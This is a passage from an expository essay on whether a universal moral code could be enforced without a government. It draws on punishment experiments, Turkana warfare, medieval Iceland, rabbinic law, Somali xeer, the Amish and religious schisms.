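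Diekmann and Przepiorka's own experiment shows how a group may get around this. They gave some members more power to punish than others. Without any discussion, the groups tended to leave the punishing to the strongest member, who did it even at a net loss. They suggest that centralized punishment may have begun this way. In a world without a government, everyone might similarly wait for the best-armed country to deal with a violator, and a country that always did so would begin to look like a ruler.

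### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that we may learn little about ordinary life from these experiments. He accepted that people pay to punish others in the laboratory, but he found hardly any evidence from small-scale societies that individuals make real sacrifices to punish free riders on their own initiative. People gossip about offenders, mock them or avoid them, all of which requires little sacrifice. When they do something harsher, they usually act together or through an accepted procedure. *Punishment*, a 2019 review of the research, raises the possibility that people punish in anonymous games because human psychology evolved in settings where somebody was usually watching and would remember.

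One reply is that a working threat seldom has to be carried out. The model in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) relies on this. Cooperating requires a sacrifice every time, but being ready to punish requires less and less sacrifice as offenders become rare. An anthropologist who spends a year in a well-behaved village may see little punishment because everybody expects offenders to be punished. This reply makes the theory hard to test, since both frequent and rare punishment seem to fit it.

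The Turkana, nomadic herders in northern Kenya, provide better evidence because offenders are less rare among them. They have no central political authority, but they raid neighbouring peoples for cattle in parties of a few hundred men, each of whom has about a one per cent chance of dying in the raid. A man who deserts or hangs back is more likely to survive, and the Turkana still benefit from the raid. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids. Most of the warriors were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Some deserted or showed cowardice, and their communities punished them with criticism, beatings and fines.

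Sarah Mathew gathered the data over nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she recruited herders visiting a town near the ethnic border because the danger of raids made it unsafe to work in the surrounding settlements. The evidence therefore consists of people's reports of raids and punishments.

Critics have argued that self-interest could explain why warriors punish cowards, because a warrior is safer when his companions stand and fight. That seems plausible for a party of ten. But in a party of three hundred, one coward makes little difference to anyone else's safety, and a man who acted alone to punish him would bear the whole burden.

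The Turkana, however, leave punishment to the offender's age-mates, a close group of men born within a few years of one another, rather than to one man. To find out what the Turkana think of people who shirk this duty, Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, told adults stories about a warrior who sees another man behave like a coward. Seventy people judged versions in which he did or didn't punish the coward, and sixty judged versions in which he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They disapproved of a warrior who did nothing, but disapproved even more of one who punished too harshly or punished the wrong man. They also thought it wrong to punish alone without consulting others, or to punish at all if one didn't belong to the proper group.

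This resembles Boyd and Richerson's second model, in which people punish those who don't punish. But Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly sanctioning a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be hard to notice, or that subtler consequences are enough.

Guala seems to be right that people rarely punish others on their own when doing so leaves them worse off. But the Turkana case shows that a people of about a million can organize punishment without a government if everyone knows whose job it is. People may also learn to organize it. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), groups of ten students played a game in which punishment worked better the more members joined in. Later groups coordinated their punishment better after receiving written advice from earlier groups or playing alongside some of their members.

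Mathew offers a more hopeful explanation of why people punish cooperators in experiments. Most participants live under states that discourage people from taking the law into their own hands, so their informal rules about punishing may have weakened. In a world without a ruler, people might develop such rules again. The 16-city results suggest the opposite, since people in places with weak legal institutions punished cooperators more, but neither explanation has been decisively tested.

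The Turkana evidence doesn't transfer easily to a universal code, because Turkana rules serve one people in its fights with others. The Turkana condemn a raid on fellow Turkana as banditry but regard a raid on a neighbouring people as a public service. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, a study of pastoral peoples, found that people were less willing to cooperate with groups whose norms differed from their own, and that differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect. If competition with outsiders created this discipline, it might be hard to sustain under a code that has no outsiders.

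### Enforcing a rule one rejects

People also enforce rules they dislike. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent their wishes because of social pressure. Someone who privately opposes a rule may praise it in public, and each person who does so adds to the pressure on the rest.

Kuran's work on the revolutions of 1989 includes an example with ten people, each of whom will oppose the government openly once a certain share of the population does. One will protest alone. Two need 20 per cent, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. Only the first person protests, because one protester in ten isn't enough for anybody else. Suppose that after a bad week, one of the people who needed 20 per cent needs only 10. She joins the first protester, which makes 20 per cent and brings in a third person, who brings in a fourth, until nine of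 the ten are protesting. An observer could hardly have noticed her change of mind beforehand.

Surveys taken afterwards suggest that hardly anyone expects such a collapse. When pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year beforehand, 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them and only 5 per cent gave an unqualified yes. People normally exaggerate in hindsight how much they foresaw, so the share who had expected it was probably even lower.

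Punishing someone for breaking a rule is a more convincing sign of sincerity than praising the rule. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy based a 2005 model on this idea. They simulated a population with a few true believers, who enforce a norm because they care about it, and a large majority who weakly oppose it. Members of the majority give in if enough of their neighbours press them to, and may then press others so as to pass for believers.

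When everyone could see the whole population, the few believers had little influence and the norm didn't spread. When people could see only their immediate neighbours, a small cluster of believers could look like a majority to those nearby. Those people complied and began to enforce the norm, which put pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm could spread across the whole population without anyone new coming to believe in it. Adding random links between distant people made this less likely.

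*Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) models a related kind of hypocrite, who breaks a rule and punishes others for breaking it. In some conditions these hypocrites can strengthen enforcement, at least for a time, by helping sincere punishers displace people who obey but don't punish.

It also makes a code's strength difficult to judge. If a tenth of the population believes in a rule and everyone else is pretending, an outsider will see people obeying and turning on those who don't, much as if everyone believed. Surveys may not help, because people who fear their neighbours may also fear the interviewer. In Kelman's terms, the people pretending are complying, and they could stop as soon as they learned how many others were pretending too.

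People everywhere can now see far beyond their own village, which makes false enforcement harder to start in the model by Centola and colleagues. But if false enforcement of a worldwide code did take hold everywhere, there would be no foreign country where people could safely say what they thought.

### Strangers and secret weapons

Most of the easily imposed sanctions on Guala's list require people to know one another. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that keeping track of everybody's reputation becomes much harder as a group grows. Each person in a village of 150 has 149 reputations to remember, but nearly all of the world's eight billion people are strangers to one another.

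The earlier calculation about fakers shows how much it matters whether word spreads. People had to catch only about one pretence in forty, but that assumed word of it reached all nine people the faker would meet next. If each of them has only a one-in-ten chance of hearing, people have to catch about one in nine, and if nobody hears, one in five. Credit records and online ratings carry reputations between strangers, but the firms that run them can call on courts. A world without a ruler would need another way to keep such records honest.

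Even with perfect records, punishment comes too late for some offences. Beatings and fines work for the Turkana because one man's cowardice seldom ruins a raid, and the raiders can punish him when they get home. Someone who releases an engineered plague may do more harm than any punishment could repair, and may not care what happens to him afterwards. Suppose a thousand people could each build a weapon that would end civilization, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of using it. The chance that at least one would use one within a century is about 63 per cent. If the code made each person ten times less likely to use one, the chance would still be nearly 10 per cent.

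Peers would have to stop work on the most dangerous weapons before anyone finished it. They have some chance if the work needs many people, since any colleague or supplier might refuse to help or raise the alarm. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of a biological weapons programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. It secretly expanded the programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections that came into force in 1975. Foreign governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

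The Soviet government hired those workers and could imprison anyone who talked, so a programme of that size would be harder to hide in a world without rulers. But if a handful of people who trusted one another could do the work in a small laboratory, they would not need a government to keep it secret.

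## How stateless communities kept their codes

Medieval Icelanders punished killers and thieves for more than three centuries without police, prisons or a king.

### Iceland

Settlers, mostly from Norway, divided up Iceland between about 870 and 930 and then founded a national assembly, the Allthing. As Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) explain in *Outcasting*, the country had a legislature and courts but no executive. Regional chieftains made the laws and picked the judges, who acted more like jurors. Every farmer had to support a chieftain but could switch chieftains each year. The one important national officer, the Lawspeaker, recited a third of the laws from memory every summer and had hardly any power.

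In Iceland, victims had to bring their own prosecutions. A court could fine a petty offender three marks. It could sentence a more serious one to lesser outlawry, which meant losing his property and spending three years abroad, or to full outlawry, which was for life. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without being punished, and the man who had won the case had a duty to do so. Anyone who sheltered the outlaw or helped him leave could become an outlaw too. An offender who didn't pay his fine faced lesser outlawry, and if he then stayed in the country, he faced full outlawry.

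Hathaway and Shapiro use "outcasting" to mean punishing someone by denying them the benefits of belonging to a community. This was a severe threat in Iceland, where few people could survive alone. Icelandic law also dealt with some second-order free riders by punishing people who kept helping an outlaw. But a poor farmer who won a case against a powerful man still had to make him pay or leave. His best hope was often to hand the claim to somebody stronger.

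Iceland's code changed a good deal. Around the year 1000, Christians and pagans came close to fighting at the Allthing and agreed to let the Lawspeaker, a pagan, decide between them. He ruled that everyone should be baptized, though people could still sacrifice to the old gods in private. Six dissenting judges out of 36 could deadlock a court, so a few years later the Icelanders added a court of appeal that decided by simple majority. *Excommunication and outlawry in the legal world of medieval Iceland* (Walgenbach, 2024) argues that the Church's practice of excommunication also shaped outlawry.

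The system ended because a few families took it over. A chieftaincy was a kind of property that its owner could sell or bequeath. There had been about 40, but by the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled nearly all of them. A farmer's right to change chieftains was of little use when the next one lived far away or belonged to the same family. The great families fought one another for decades, some of them as followers of the Norwegian king, and the Icelanders accepted his rule between 1262 and 1264.

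Icelandic law didn't stop one man from collecting chieftaincies, and it is hard to see who could have enforced a rule against this on the strongest families. Even without Norway, one of those families might have ended up ruling Iceland. The same might happen under a universal code, even though there would be no foreign king to take over.

Modern anarchists have looked to medieval Iceland as a working example of a society without a state. Gogłoza criticizes this reading in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*. Iceland managed without a government for a long time, but some people always had power over others. Chieftains made the laws, and some of the population, perhaps 50,000 in all, were slaves in the early period.

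### Rabbinic law in the diaspora

Jewish law has lasted much longer and in many more countries. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70, rabbis gradually replaced priests as its main interpreters. They compiled the Mishnah, a collection of laws, around 200, and later rabbis debated it in the Talmud. For most of the following centuries, no court had authority over all Jews. A rabbi with a difficult case wrote to a more learned one, and copies of the answers, called responsa, became precedents. A scholar's influence rested mostly on his reputation.

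This worked partly because rabbis tolerated some differences. In 1565 Joseph Karo, who came from a Spanish Jewish family, published a code of law, the *Shulchan Aruch*. Moses Isserles of Kraków soon added notes wherever the customs of central and eastern European Jews differed. Jews came to use the code and the notes together, so their standard law book records both sets of practices.

A community's strongest punishment was the ban, or *herem*, which forbade other Jews to deal with the offender. Its force depended greatly on the person banned, as two cases from seventeenth-century Amsterdam show. Uriel da Costa, who had denied that the soul is immortal, spent years in isolation. By his own account, he eventually recanted in the synagogue and submitted to a whipping. He killed himself in 1640. The community banned the philosopher Baruch Spinoza in 1656, but he had Christian friends, learned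 to grind lenses, and never asked to return.

Rabbinic courts also relied on governments. Medieval kings often let Jewish communities judge their own members, partly because the communities collected taxes for them. In some places officials also carried out a Jewish court's sentences. The rabbis accepted the third-century principle that "the law of the land is the law". Jewish communities in the diaspora therefore did not have to divide up territory or control armies, both of which a singleton has to do.

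The wording of the oldest laws hardly changed, but their effect did, so comparing copies of the Bible would not reveal the change. The Bible cancels debts every seventh year, and people became unwilling to lend as that year approached. According to the Mishnah, the sage Hillel introduced a document that let a lender transfer the debts owed to him to a court, which could still collect them. The Bible also allows a man several wives. Around 1000, rabbis in the Rhineland prohibited this under threat of excommunication, a ruling traditionally credited to Gershom of Mainz. Many Jews in Muslim countries never adopted the ruling, and some Yemeni men still had two wives when they moved to Israel around 1950.

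Jewish courts lost most of their power when European states made Jews citizens, as France did in 1790 and 1791. Governments that gave Jews equal rights also expected them to use the same courts as everyone else. Many Jews still follow rabbinic law, mostly by choice outside Israel. In Israel, rabbinical courts control Jewish marriage and divorce.

### Somali customary law

Somalis have used an unwritten customary law called *xeer* for centuries, and they relied on it heavily after their national government collapsed in 1991. According to *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (Le Sage, 2005), respected elders act as judges. They have to follow precedent in common kinds of cases, and people remember the precedents through well-known proverbs. The elders work out their own answers in new kinds of cases and may ask religious leaders for advice on especially hard ones.

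The usual penalty for killing a man is 100 camels, and for killing a woman it is 50. Of the 100, about a dozen go immediately to the victim's household and about two dozen to the closest relatives. The rest go to a wider group of kin over an agreed period. The killer's whole kin group pays. If the group refuses, the victim's clan may kill him or one of his relatives, which can start a cycle of revenge.

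If 500 men equally share a payment of 100 camels for a killing, the killer himself pays only a fifth of a camel, which would hardly deter anyone. But the other 499 have a reason to restrain him, because they would share the payment and might become targets for revenge. They also know him far better than an outsider could. Each of them might still leave it to the others to restrain him, and Le Sage reports that members often resist paying for someone else's offence. After too many violations, some break away and form a new group.

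Kin groups also help people deal with strangers. Two Somalis who have never met can compare their ancestors and work out who would have to pay if one of them injured the other. Neither needs to know the other's reputation, so the system can cover millions of people. Elders hear each case at the lowest possible level of the clan system, from the immediate family up to the whole clan.

A worldwide code might hold employers or towns liable in the same way. If a whole town had to pay for the damage its residents did, people would have a reason to ask what was going on in a nearby laboratory, though no town could pay for the damage from an engineered plague.

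The system doesn't treat everyone equally. Elders usually look for a settlement both sides will accept, which makes payment more likely but often gives the victim's side less than the law prescribes. The amount may also depend on the size and wealth of the clans. In Somaliland, the self-governing north-west, elders routinely pressed women to settle out of court and give up rights they had under state or Islamic law. *Rethinking customary law in Somaliland* credits xeer with helping keep the peace there but argues that formal courts should handle crimes such as rape.

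Xeer also failed to stop the militias that fought over Somalia in the early 1990s. Elders regained authority only as the militias split and their leaders ran short of money. Elders can use xeer to settle a killing between two families, but a commander with hundreds of armed men has much less reason to accept their decision.

Le Sage notes a disagreement over whether there is a single xeer. Some regard it as a collection of agreements between particular neighbouring groups, while others stress that all the clans share its main principles. Parts of xeer have also changed. Islamic law has largely shaped its rules on family and property, and ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organization, describes a project in which communities revised their customary law to include women and young people and put it in writing.

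The Somali code has nevertheless survived a government that tried to abolish its central rule. Siad Barre's regime outlawed collective responsibility in 1971 but gave up in 1974, because the public strongly resisted and the regime could barely apply the law among nomads. Even now many Somalis prefer the elders to the state. In a survey reported by IDLO, an international organization that promotes the rule of law, fewer than 30 per cent said they would take a dispute to the formal courts.

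### The Amish Ordnung

The Amish call their rules for daily life the *Ordnung*, or "order". The rules are mostly unwritten, and each congregation reviews its own twice a year, before communion. If a baptized member breaks a serious rule and won't repent, the other members shun that person. They typically won't eat at the same table as the person or accept goods or services from them. People who grow up Amish but leave before baptism usually aren't shunned.

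The stricter Amish groups seem to keep more of their children in the church. In the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, in the early 2000s, the relatively liberal New Order churches kept roughly 60 per cent, while the stricter Andy Weaver churches kept well over 90. Shunning may explain part of the difference, but children in the strictest groups also have fewer contacts and skills that would help them outside.

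The Amish have repeatedly split over shunning. They became a separate group in 1693, when Jakob Ammann broke with other Swiss Anabaptists who wouldn't shun as strictly as he did. In Ohio, the founders of the Swartzentruber churches broke away in the 1910s and the founders of the Andy Weaver churches in the 1950s, both largely because they thought their neighbours were too lenient towards members who had joined other churches. A congregation that shuns someone needs neighbouring congregations to do the same, so a disagreement about one offender can divide whole churches.

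The Amish refuse to fight, and they depend on the United States for defence and protection from criminals. American courts can also weaken their sanctions. In 1947 an Ohio jury awarded $5,000 to Andrew Yoder, whose former church had shunned him after he joined one that allowed cars. He had wanted a car to take his sick daughter to the doctor.

### The communities that failed

These codes are well known because they lasted. If a hundred exiled communities had practised the ban and only two had survived, someone who studied only those two might well credit the ban for their survival. The Jews of Kaifeng, in China, did not keep their code, though they began with much the same law as the Jews of Poland and faced little interference from their neighbours. They lost touch with Jews elsewhere and married into the surrounding population, and by the middle of the nineteenth century they had no rabbi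 and nobody who could read their scrolls.

Studying American communes avoids this problem, because historians have records of many that failed. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined 83 nineteenth-century communes to test whether they lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, such as fasting, giving up alcohol or cutting ties with outsiders. Such demands may keep out people who wouldn't do their share of the work, because someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to accept them.

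The religious communes made more than twice as many demands of their members as the secular ones and generally lasted longer. The more demanding religious communes outlasted the less demanding ones, but extra demands made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted. In an earlier study of 200 communes, Richard Sosis had found that 39 per cent of the religious ones were still running after twenty years, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

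If demands on members worked only by deterring free riders, they should have helped the secular communes too. Perhaps people accept an arbitrary rule more readily when they think God wants it. Some communes may also have had more rules because they had lasted long enough to add them.

*Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) mentions another explanation, from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting one. A bad harvest doesn't prove the members of a religious commune wrong, because they expect their main reward after death.

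A study of 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 counts against a general advantage for religion. It found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after accounting for other differences. The number of people in a commune, whether it owned its land, and how long it had already lasted mattered instead.

But five years is a short time, and religion could have helped some communes survive long enough to become fairly secure. The communes had also volunteered for a directory that excluded groups that stopped members from leaving. The directory didn't include Hutterite colonies or traditional monasteries, which are among the longest-lived religious communities.

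### When there is nowhere to send people

People living under a universal code could do without the armies that protected Jews and the Amish, but they would still need a way to deal with offenders. Most of these communities could expel offenders or let them leave. Around 982 an Icelandic assembly sentenced Erik the Red to three years' outlawry for killings in a feud. According to the sagas, he spent the time exploring Greenland and then returned to Iceland to recruit settlers.

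People who simply disagree with a code can leave too. The Amish church consists of those who chose to join it, and it no longer has to deal with the minority who didn't. The strict communes had the same advantage, since their demands put off people who weren't committed. A code that is supposed to include everyone can't be limited to people who accept it. If it covered eight billion people and 15 per cent of each generation rejected it, 1.2 billion dissenters would remain within it.

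People can deny an offender trade, trust and marriage without sending him anywhere. Full outlawry in Iceland worked this way, because nobody was allowed to help the outlaw escape abroad. Exclusion may even be more frightening when there is nowhere else to go. After his Jewish community expelled him, Spinoza could live among Christians, but under a universal code he would have faced the same ban in every town.

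That may be true for one outcast, but several outcasts can help each other. In the earlier model of a self-enforcing code, a follower in a world of followers gets 4 per meeting and a lone outcast gets nothing. If outcasts meet only one another, each gets 2, so they lose half as much by being excluded. A code that excludes enough people therefore makes it possible for them to form a community of their own. Icelandic law discouraged this by letting an outlaw earn a full pardon for killing three other outlaws, which gave outlaws good reason not to trust one another.

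The medieval Catholic Church probably came closest to testing exclusion on people who had nowhere else to go. It covered nearly all of western Europe, and few people could easily move beyond its reach. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, major excommunication barred everyone from talking, eating or doing business with the offender. Offenders also had reason to fear for their souls.

The Church had a pope and an elaborate system of courts, so excommunication wasn't peer enforcement in a world without rulers. Even with these institutions, it didn't always work. Canon lawyers regarded it as a medicine and held that a court should lift the sentence if the offender clearly had no intention of obeying. The Church could ask kings for help, though Louis IX of France refused because he thought it would lead to serious injustice. In England, a bishop could have the sheriff imprison someone who had lived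 under excommunication for forty days without giving in.

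## Why shared doctrines split

People can shut out an offender only if they agree who the offender is. In 1054 a cardinal from Rome left a document on the altar of Hagia Sophia excommunicating the patriarch of Constantinople. The patriarch excommunicated the cardinal in return, and each man thought he was defending the one true church.

Sooner or later, most large communities of belief have failed to meet the condition of agreement, though for different reasons.

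### Succession, wording and rival powers

When Muhammad died in 632, he left no successor whom all Muslims recognized. A meeting in Medina chose Abu Bakr, his close companion. Others believed that Muhammad had already chosen Ali, his cousin and son-in-law, by telling a crowd a few months earlier that anyone who had him as *mawla* also had Ali as *mawla*. Sunni Muslims generally accept that he said this. But *mawla* can mean "master" or "friend", so Muslims who agreed on what he said could still disagree about who should lead them.

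The dispute turned violent, and in 680 the caliph's army killed Ali's son Husayn at Karbala. Shia Muslims came to believe that God had guided Ali and certain of his descendants, the imams, to interpret Islam without error. They then disagreed about which descendants. After the sixth imam died in 765, some followed the line of one son and became the Ismailis, while others followed the line of another and became the Twelvers. If a shared moral code has a founder, people may fight over who speaks for that founder even when there is no ruler to succeed.

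At the Council of Chalcedon in 451, Christian bishops split over whether to say that Christ was "from" or "in" two natures, divine and human. Their first draft said "from", which people who thought he had only one nature after the two were united could also accept. The pope's representatives threatened to leave, the emperor's officials put pressure on the bishops, and the final wording was "in". Most Egyptian Christians and many Syrians rejected it. Emperors then tried to impose it by exiling bishops and sending soldiers, which made it look like the government's creed. In 482 the emperor Zeno tried a formula that avoided the disputed words, and Rome responded by breaking off relations with Constantinople for 35 years.

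In 1973 the pope and the head of Egypt's Coptic Church signed a joint statement about Christ that left out the old formulas. They could agree about the doctrine, but the churches are still separate. By 1973 each had its own clergy, saints and martyrs.

The quarrel of 1054 was partly about a word that western churches had added to the creed to say that the Holy Spirit comes from the Father "and the Son". Eastern bishops held that only a general council could change the creed, while popes claimed the final authority to decide. The two sides therefore had no judge they both accepted to settle the dispute. Few ordinary Christians noticed the split at first, and the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204 probably did more than the quarrel to make it permanent. When delegates at Florence agreed in 1439 to reunite the churches, most eastern clergy and laypeople refused to accept the agreement.

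The Soviet Union and China shared a secular doctrine, but they fell out over Lenin's teachings in much the same way. In 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin and declared that communist countries could avoid war with capitalist ones. Mao Zedong came to regard this as a betrayal of Lenin, and each party published long arguments from Lenin's works to show that the other had abandoned him. The Soviet government refused in 1959 to give China a sample atomic bomb, and withdrew its experts the next year. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Historians disagree about how much of this was ideology and how much was rivalry between two powerful states. The two are hard to separate because whichever party led the communist movement would also decide what Lenin had meant.

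### Printing presses and princes

The Protestant Reformation had a new medium, print, and powerful protectors. The 30 works Martin Luther published between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers also wrote pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud.

In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin measured how much printing mattered by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that didn't. The comparison alone would mislead, because printers preferred large cities and places with bishops or universities, and cities with bishops tended to stay Catholic. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg had invented the press. Printing spread outward from Mainz because Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the recipe for metal type secret. If distance from Mainz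 affected religion only through printing, then printing must explain any tendency of nearer cities to turn Protestant that remains after adjusting for other differences.

Rubin found that cities with a printing press were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In a 2012 working paper, Rubin estimated the difference at 52.1 points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600, so printing seems to have mattered most at the start.

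These numbers depend heavily on the method. When Rubin adjusted for differences between cities but didn't use distance from Mainz in this way, he found no clear effect in 1530, an effect of 9.4 points by 1560 and one of 11 points by 1600. Another statistical method gave a slightly negative estimate for 1600, though it was too imprecise to mean much. Mainz is also in the middle of the region where the Reformation began. Rubin adjusted for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the homes of Luther and his fellow reformer Huldrych Zwingli, but Mainz's position might still matter in some other way. Pettegree and Hall's *Reformation and the Book* also warns against assuming that printing played the same part elsewhere as in Germany.

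Reformers also needed protection from arrest, which printing couldn't provide. After the emperor declared Luther an outlaw in 1521, the ruler of Saxony hid him in a castle. City councils brought in sympathetic preachers, and 50 of the empire's 65 free cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. From 1555, most German princes could choose between Lutheranism and Catholicism for their territories. Rubin himself thinks politics helps explain why the Reformation lasted.

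In a world without rulers, dissenters would have neither princes to protect them nor an emperor to hunt them down. Anyone with a new reading of the code could spread it far more easily than Luther spread his.

### One interpreter or none

Luther rejected the pope's authority and appealed to the Bible. In 1529 he and Zwingli met at Marburg to try to unite their movements. They agreed on fourteen of fifteen articles of faith, but not on the bread in communion. Jesus had said "This is my body", and Luther took "is" literally, while Zwingli thought it meant "signifies". Nobody had the authority to decide between them. Most of Europe's Lutheran and Reformed churches didn't formally recognize each other's communion until 1973.

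American Protestants who wanted to end such divisions also split. Several groups united in 1832 to follow the Bible alone, and many became known as the Disciples of Christ. According to the North American Mission Board's *Major American Denominations*, some members came to feel the movement had drifted from its purpose, and in 1906 they asked census takers to list the Churches of Christ separately. Their motto included the promise to be silent where the Scriptures are silent. One of their disputes was over organs in church. The New Testament doesn't mention them, which some people took as permission and others as a ban.

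The Catholic Church has about 1.27 billion members and one official interpreter of its doctrine. Having a single interpreter seems to have prevented many small splits, partly because popes could find a place for dissenters. The Waldensians and the Franciscans both began as poor laymen who wanted to preach. The Church condemned the Waldensians in 1184, and they became a separate body that still exists. A generation later Pope Innocent III approved the followers of Francis of Assisi, and they stayed in the Church.

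When the Church did split, the split was sometimes enormous. It lost much of northern Europe in the Reformation. From 1378 to 1417 it had two and later three rival popes, so people disagreed about who held the office meant to settle disputes. A central authority may therefore lead to fewer but larger splits, since a small group gains little by defying it and a large one may survive. But this pattern looks stronger than it was, because popes and kings destroyed some of the smaller movements by force, including the Cathars of southern France.

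Force can't explain why so few Catholics have founded rival churches since the nineteenth century. Some did after 1870, when a council declared that the pope could teach infallibly, but these Old Catholic churches remained small. Perhaps Catholics who disagree with the pope now find it easier to ignore him. Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on artificial contraception in 1968, and surveys have long found that most American Catholics reject it. They remain in the pope's church but interpret its moral code differently. If a code had to govern without a ruler, this would count as a failure to agree, even without a schism.

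The Baha'i Faith, which began in nineteenth-century Iran, tried to prevent schism from the start. Its founder, Baha'u'llah, named his son Abdu'l-Baha in writing as the authorized interpreter of his works. Abdu'l-Baha appointed his grandson, Shoghi Effendi, in the same way. Baha'is expel people who set up a rival leadership and avoid contact with them.

This has worked very well so far. The community has perhaps five to eight million members, and its breakaway groups seem to have a few thousand at most. But one of Abdu'l-Baha's half-brothers led a breakaway, and Shoghi Effendi died in 1957 without children or a named successor. Since 1963 an elected council of nine has led the community. It makes new rules but doesn't claim his authority to interpret scripture. An AI interpreter would not leave the role vacant by dying. The Baha'is have also never controlled a state, so no government has had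 a reason to back one faction against another.

### Counting denominations

Protestants seem to have split many times because they have no central interpreter. Zurlo (2025), in *World Christianity*, estimates that there were 2,000 Christian denominations in 1900 and 50,000 in 2025. The number doubled about every 27 years on average, while the number of Christians grew less than fivefold over the whole period.

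But the figure of 50,000 overstates the number of rival versions of Christianity. The World Christian Database's *Glossary* (2025) defines a denomination as an autonomous church or group of congregations "usually within a specific country". Researchers add up the national totals, so many denominations are counted in more than one country, as Pew Research Center (2011) noted about an earlier count. A church that sends missionaries to thirty countries can add thirty denominations to the total without any disagreement.

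Catholic Fidelity's *How Many Protestant Denominations Are There?*, a page by Catholic apologists, points out that a related encyclopedia listed 242 Roman Catholic denominations, apparently by counting the one Church separately in each country. The encyclopedia also listed 6,222 denominations in the United States, where the U.S. Religion Census (2012) reported on 236 religious bodies. The census wasn't meant to count every independent congregation, but a gap that large shows how much the total depends on the definition of a denomination.

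The count also gives a tiny church the same weight as a huge one. Some denominations have no more than 100 members, according to the Lausanne Movement, an evangelical network. *Status of Global Christianity, 2025, in the Context of 1900–2050* (Zurlo, Johnson and Crossing, 2025) puts Catholics at 48 per cent of all Christians. Two Christians picked at random therefore have nearly a one-in-four chance of both being Catholic. If there were 50,000 denominations of equal size, the chance that both belonged to the same one would be one in 50,000.

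Some of the growth is surely real. Zurlo attributes much of it to schisms among Protestants, the rise of Pentecostalism and the founding of indigenous churches around the world. But a new church in Kenya or Brazil may consist mostly of converts who never belonged to an older church, so its founding isn't necessarily a schism.

### Repetition, policing and boredom

People can disagree about a single word, so agreement among millions is perhaps more surprising than a split. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, in *Modes of Religiosity*, offers an explanation based on memory. People who hear the same teachings every week remember them as general knowledge, like the capital of France, and quickly notice if a preacher changes something. They also perform familiar rituals without much thought, so they are less likely to invent their own meanings. But people remember rare and frightening rituals,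 such as violent initiations, vividly and reach their own conclusions about what they meant.

Repetition does little to stop someone who intends to change the doctrine. Whitehouse therefore expects religions of this kind to develop a central authority, with officials who watch for heresy and punish it. Repetition also bores followers, which makes them more willing to listen to something new.

He based the theory on the Kivung, a religious movement in Papua New Guinea whose followers expect their ancestors to return from the dead with Western goods. *The role for simulations in theory construction for the social sciences* (Whitehouse, Kahn and colleagues, 2012) describes how leaders at a coastal settlement train speakers for each village and send out patrols to collect taxes and check the teaching. The speakers give two speeches a week and cover ten laws every five weeks. Even so, most villages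 produce a splinter group about every five years.

Whitehouse observed one of these groups in the late 1980s. A young man called Tanotka seemed to be possessed by an ancestor, and people in two villages took this as a sign that the dead would soon return. They gave up Western clothes, danced in rings, held a mass marriage and feasted until the food ran out. After a few months, a government patrol ordered them home. Most blamed the Devil for the failure and went back to the ordinary rituals with new enthusiasm. So a split can strengthen the main body, at least if the split rests on a prophecy that soon fails.

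Whitehouse and colleagues report that researchers have tested the wider theory against more than 100 case studies from history, archaeology and anthropology. Some historians and ethnographers think it divides religions too sharply into two kinds. The claim about boredom has weaker support. The theory began with the Kivung, so that case can't test it independently, and people who had waited years for their ancestors had reason to be disappointed as well as bored.

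Computer models don't settle the matter either, because the splits in them depend on rules the researchers chose. In one model, simulated followers accept new ideas once their motivation falls below a threshold, and the breakaways follow from that assumption. In another, a single religion with no rivals still splintered about every 200 simulated years, but the researchers had included a rule that a group may splinter once it can no longer attract outsiders. That result is therefore weak evidence that a universal code would split.

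The need for policing is a more serious problem for a code without a ruler. Its followers could repeat the same lessons every week without any government, but if Whitehouse is right, they would still need somebody to deal with determined heretics. In the Kivung, whoever does this also collects taxes.

### The same words, different laws

Muslims date the standard text of the Qur'an to the caliph Uthman, around 650. Its wording has changed very little since, although early manuscripts contain some variants and there are several accepted ways of reciting it. Yet jurists who shared this text soon formed many schools of law, four of which survive among Sunnis alone.

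The Qur'an requires a divorced woman to wait three *quru'* before she remarries. Hanafi jurists take the word to mean menstrual periods, while Maliki and Shafi'i jurists take it to mean the intervals between them. One school may therefore consider her free to remarry while another still allows her husband to take her back. More accurate copying wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the schools all have the same word. Hobbes's problem of interpretation therefore arises even in a community that has preserved its text almost perfectly.

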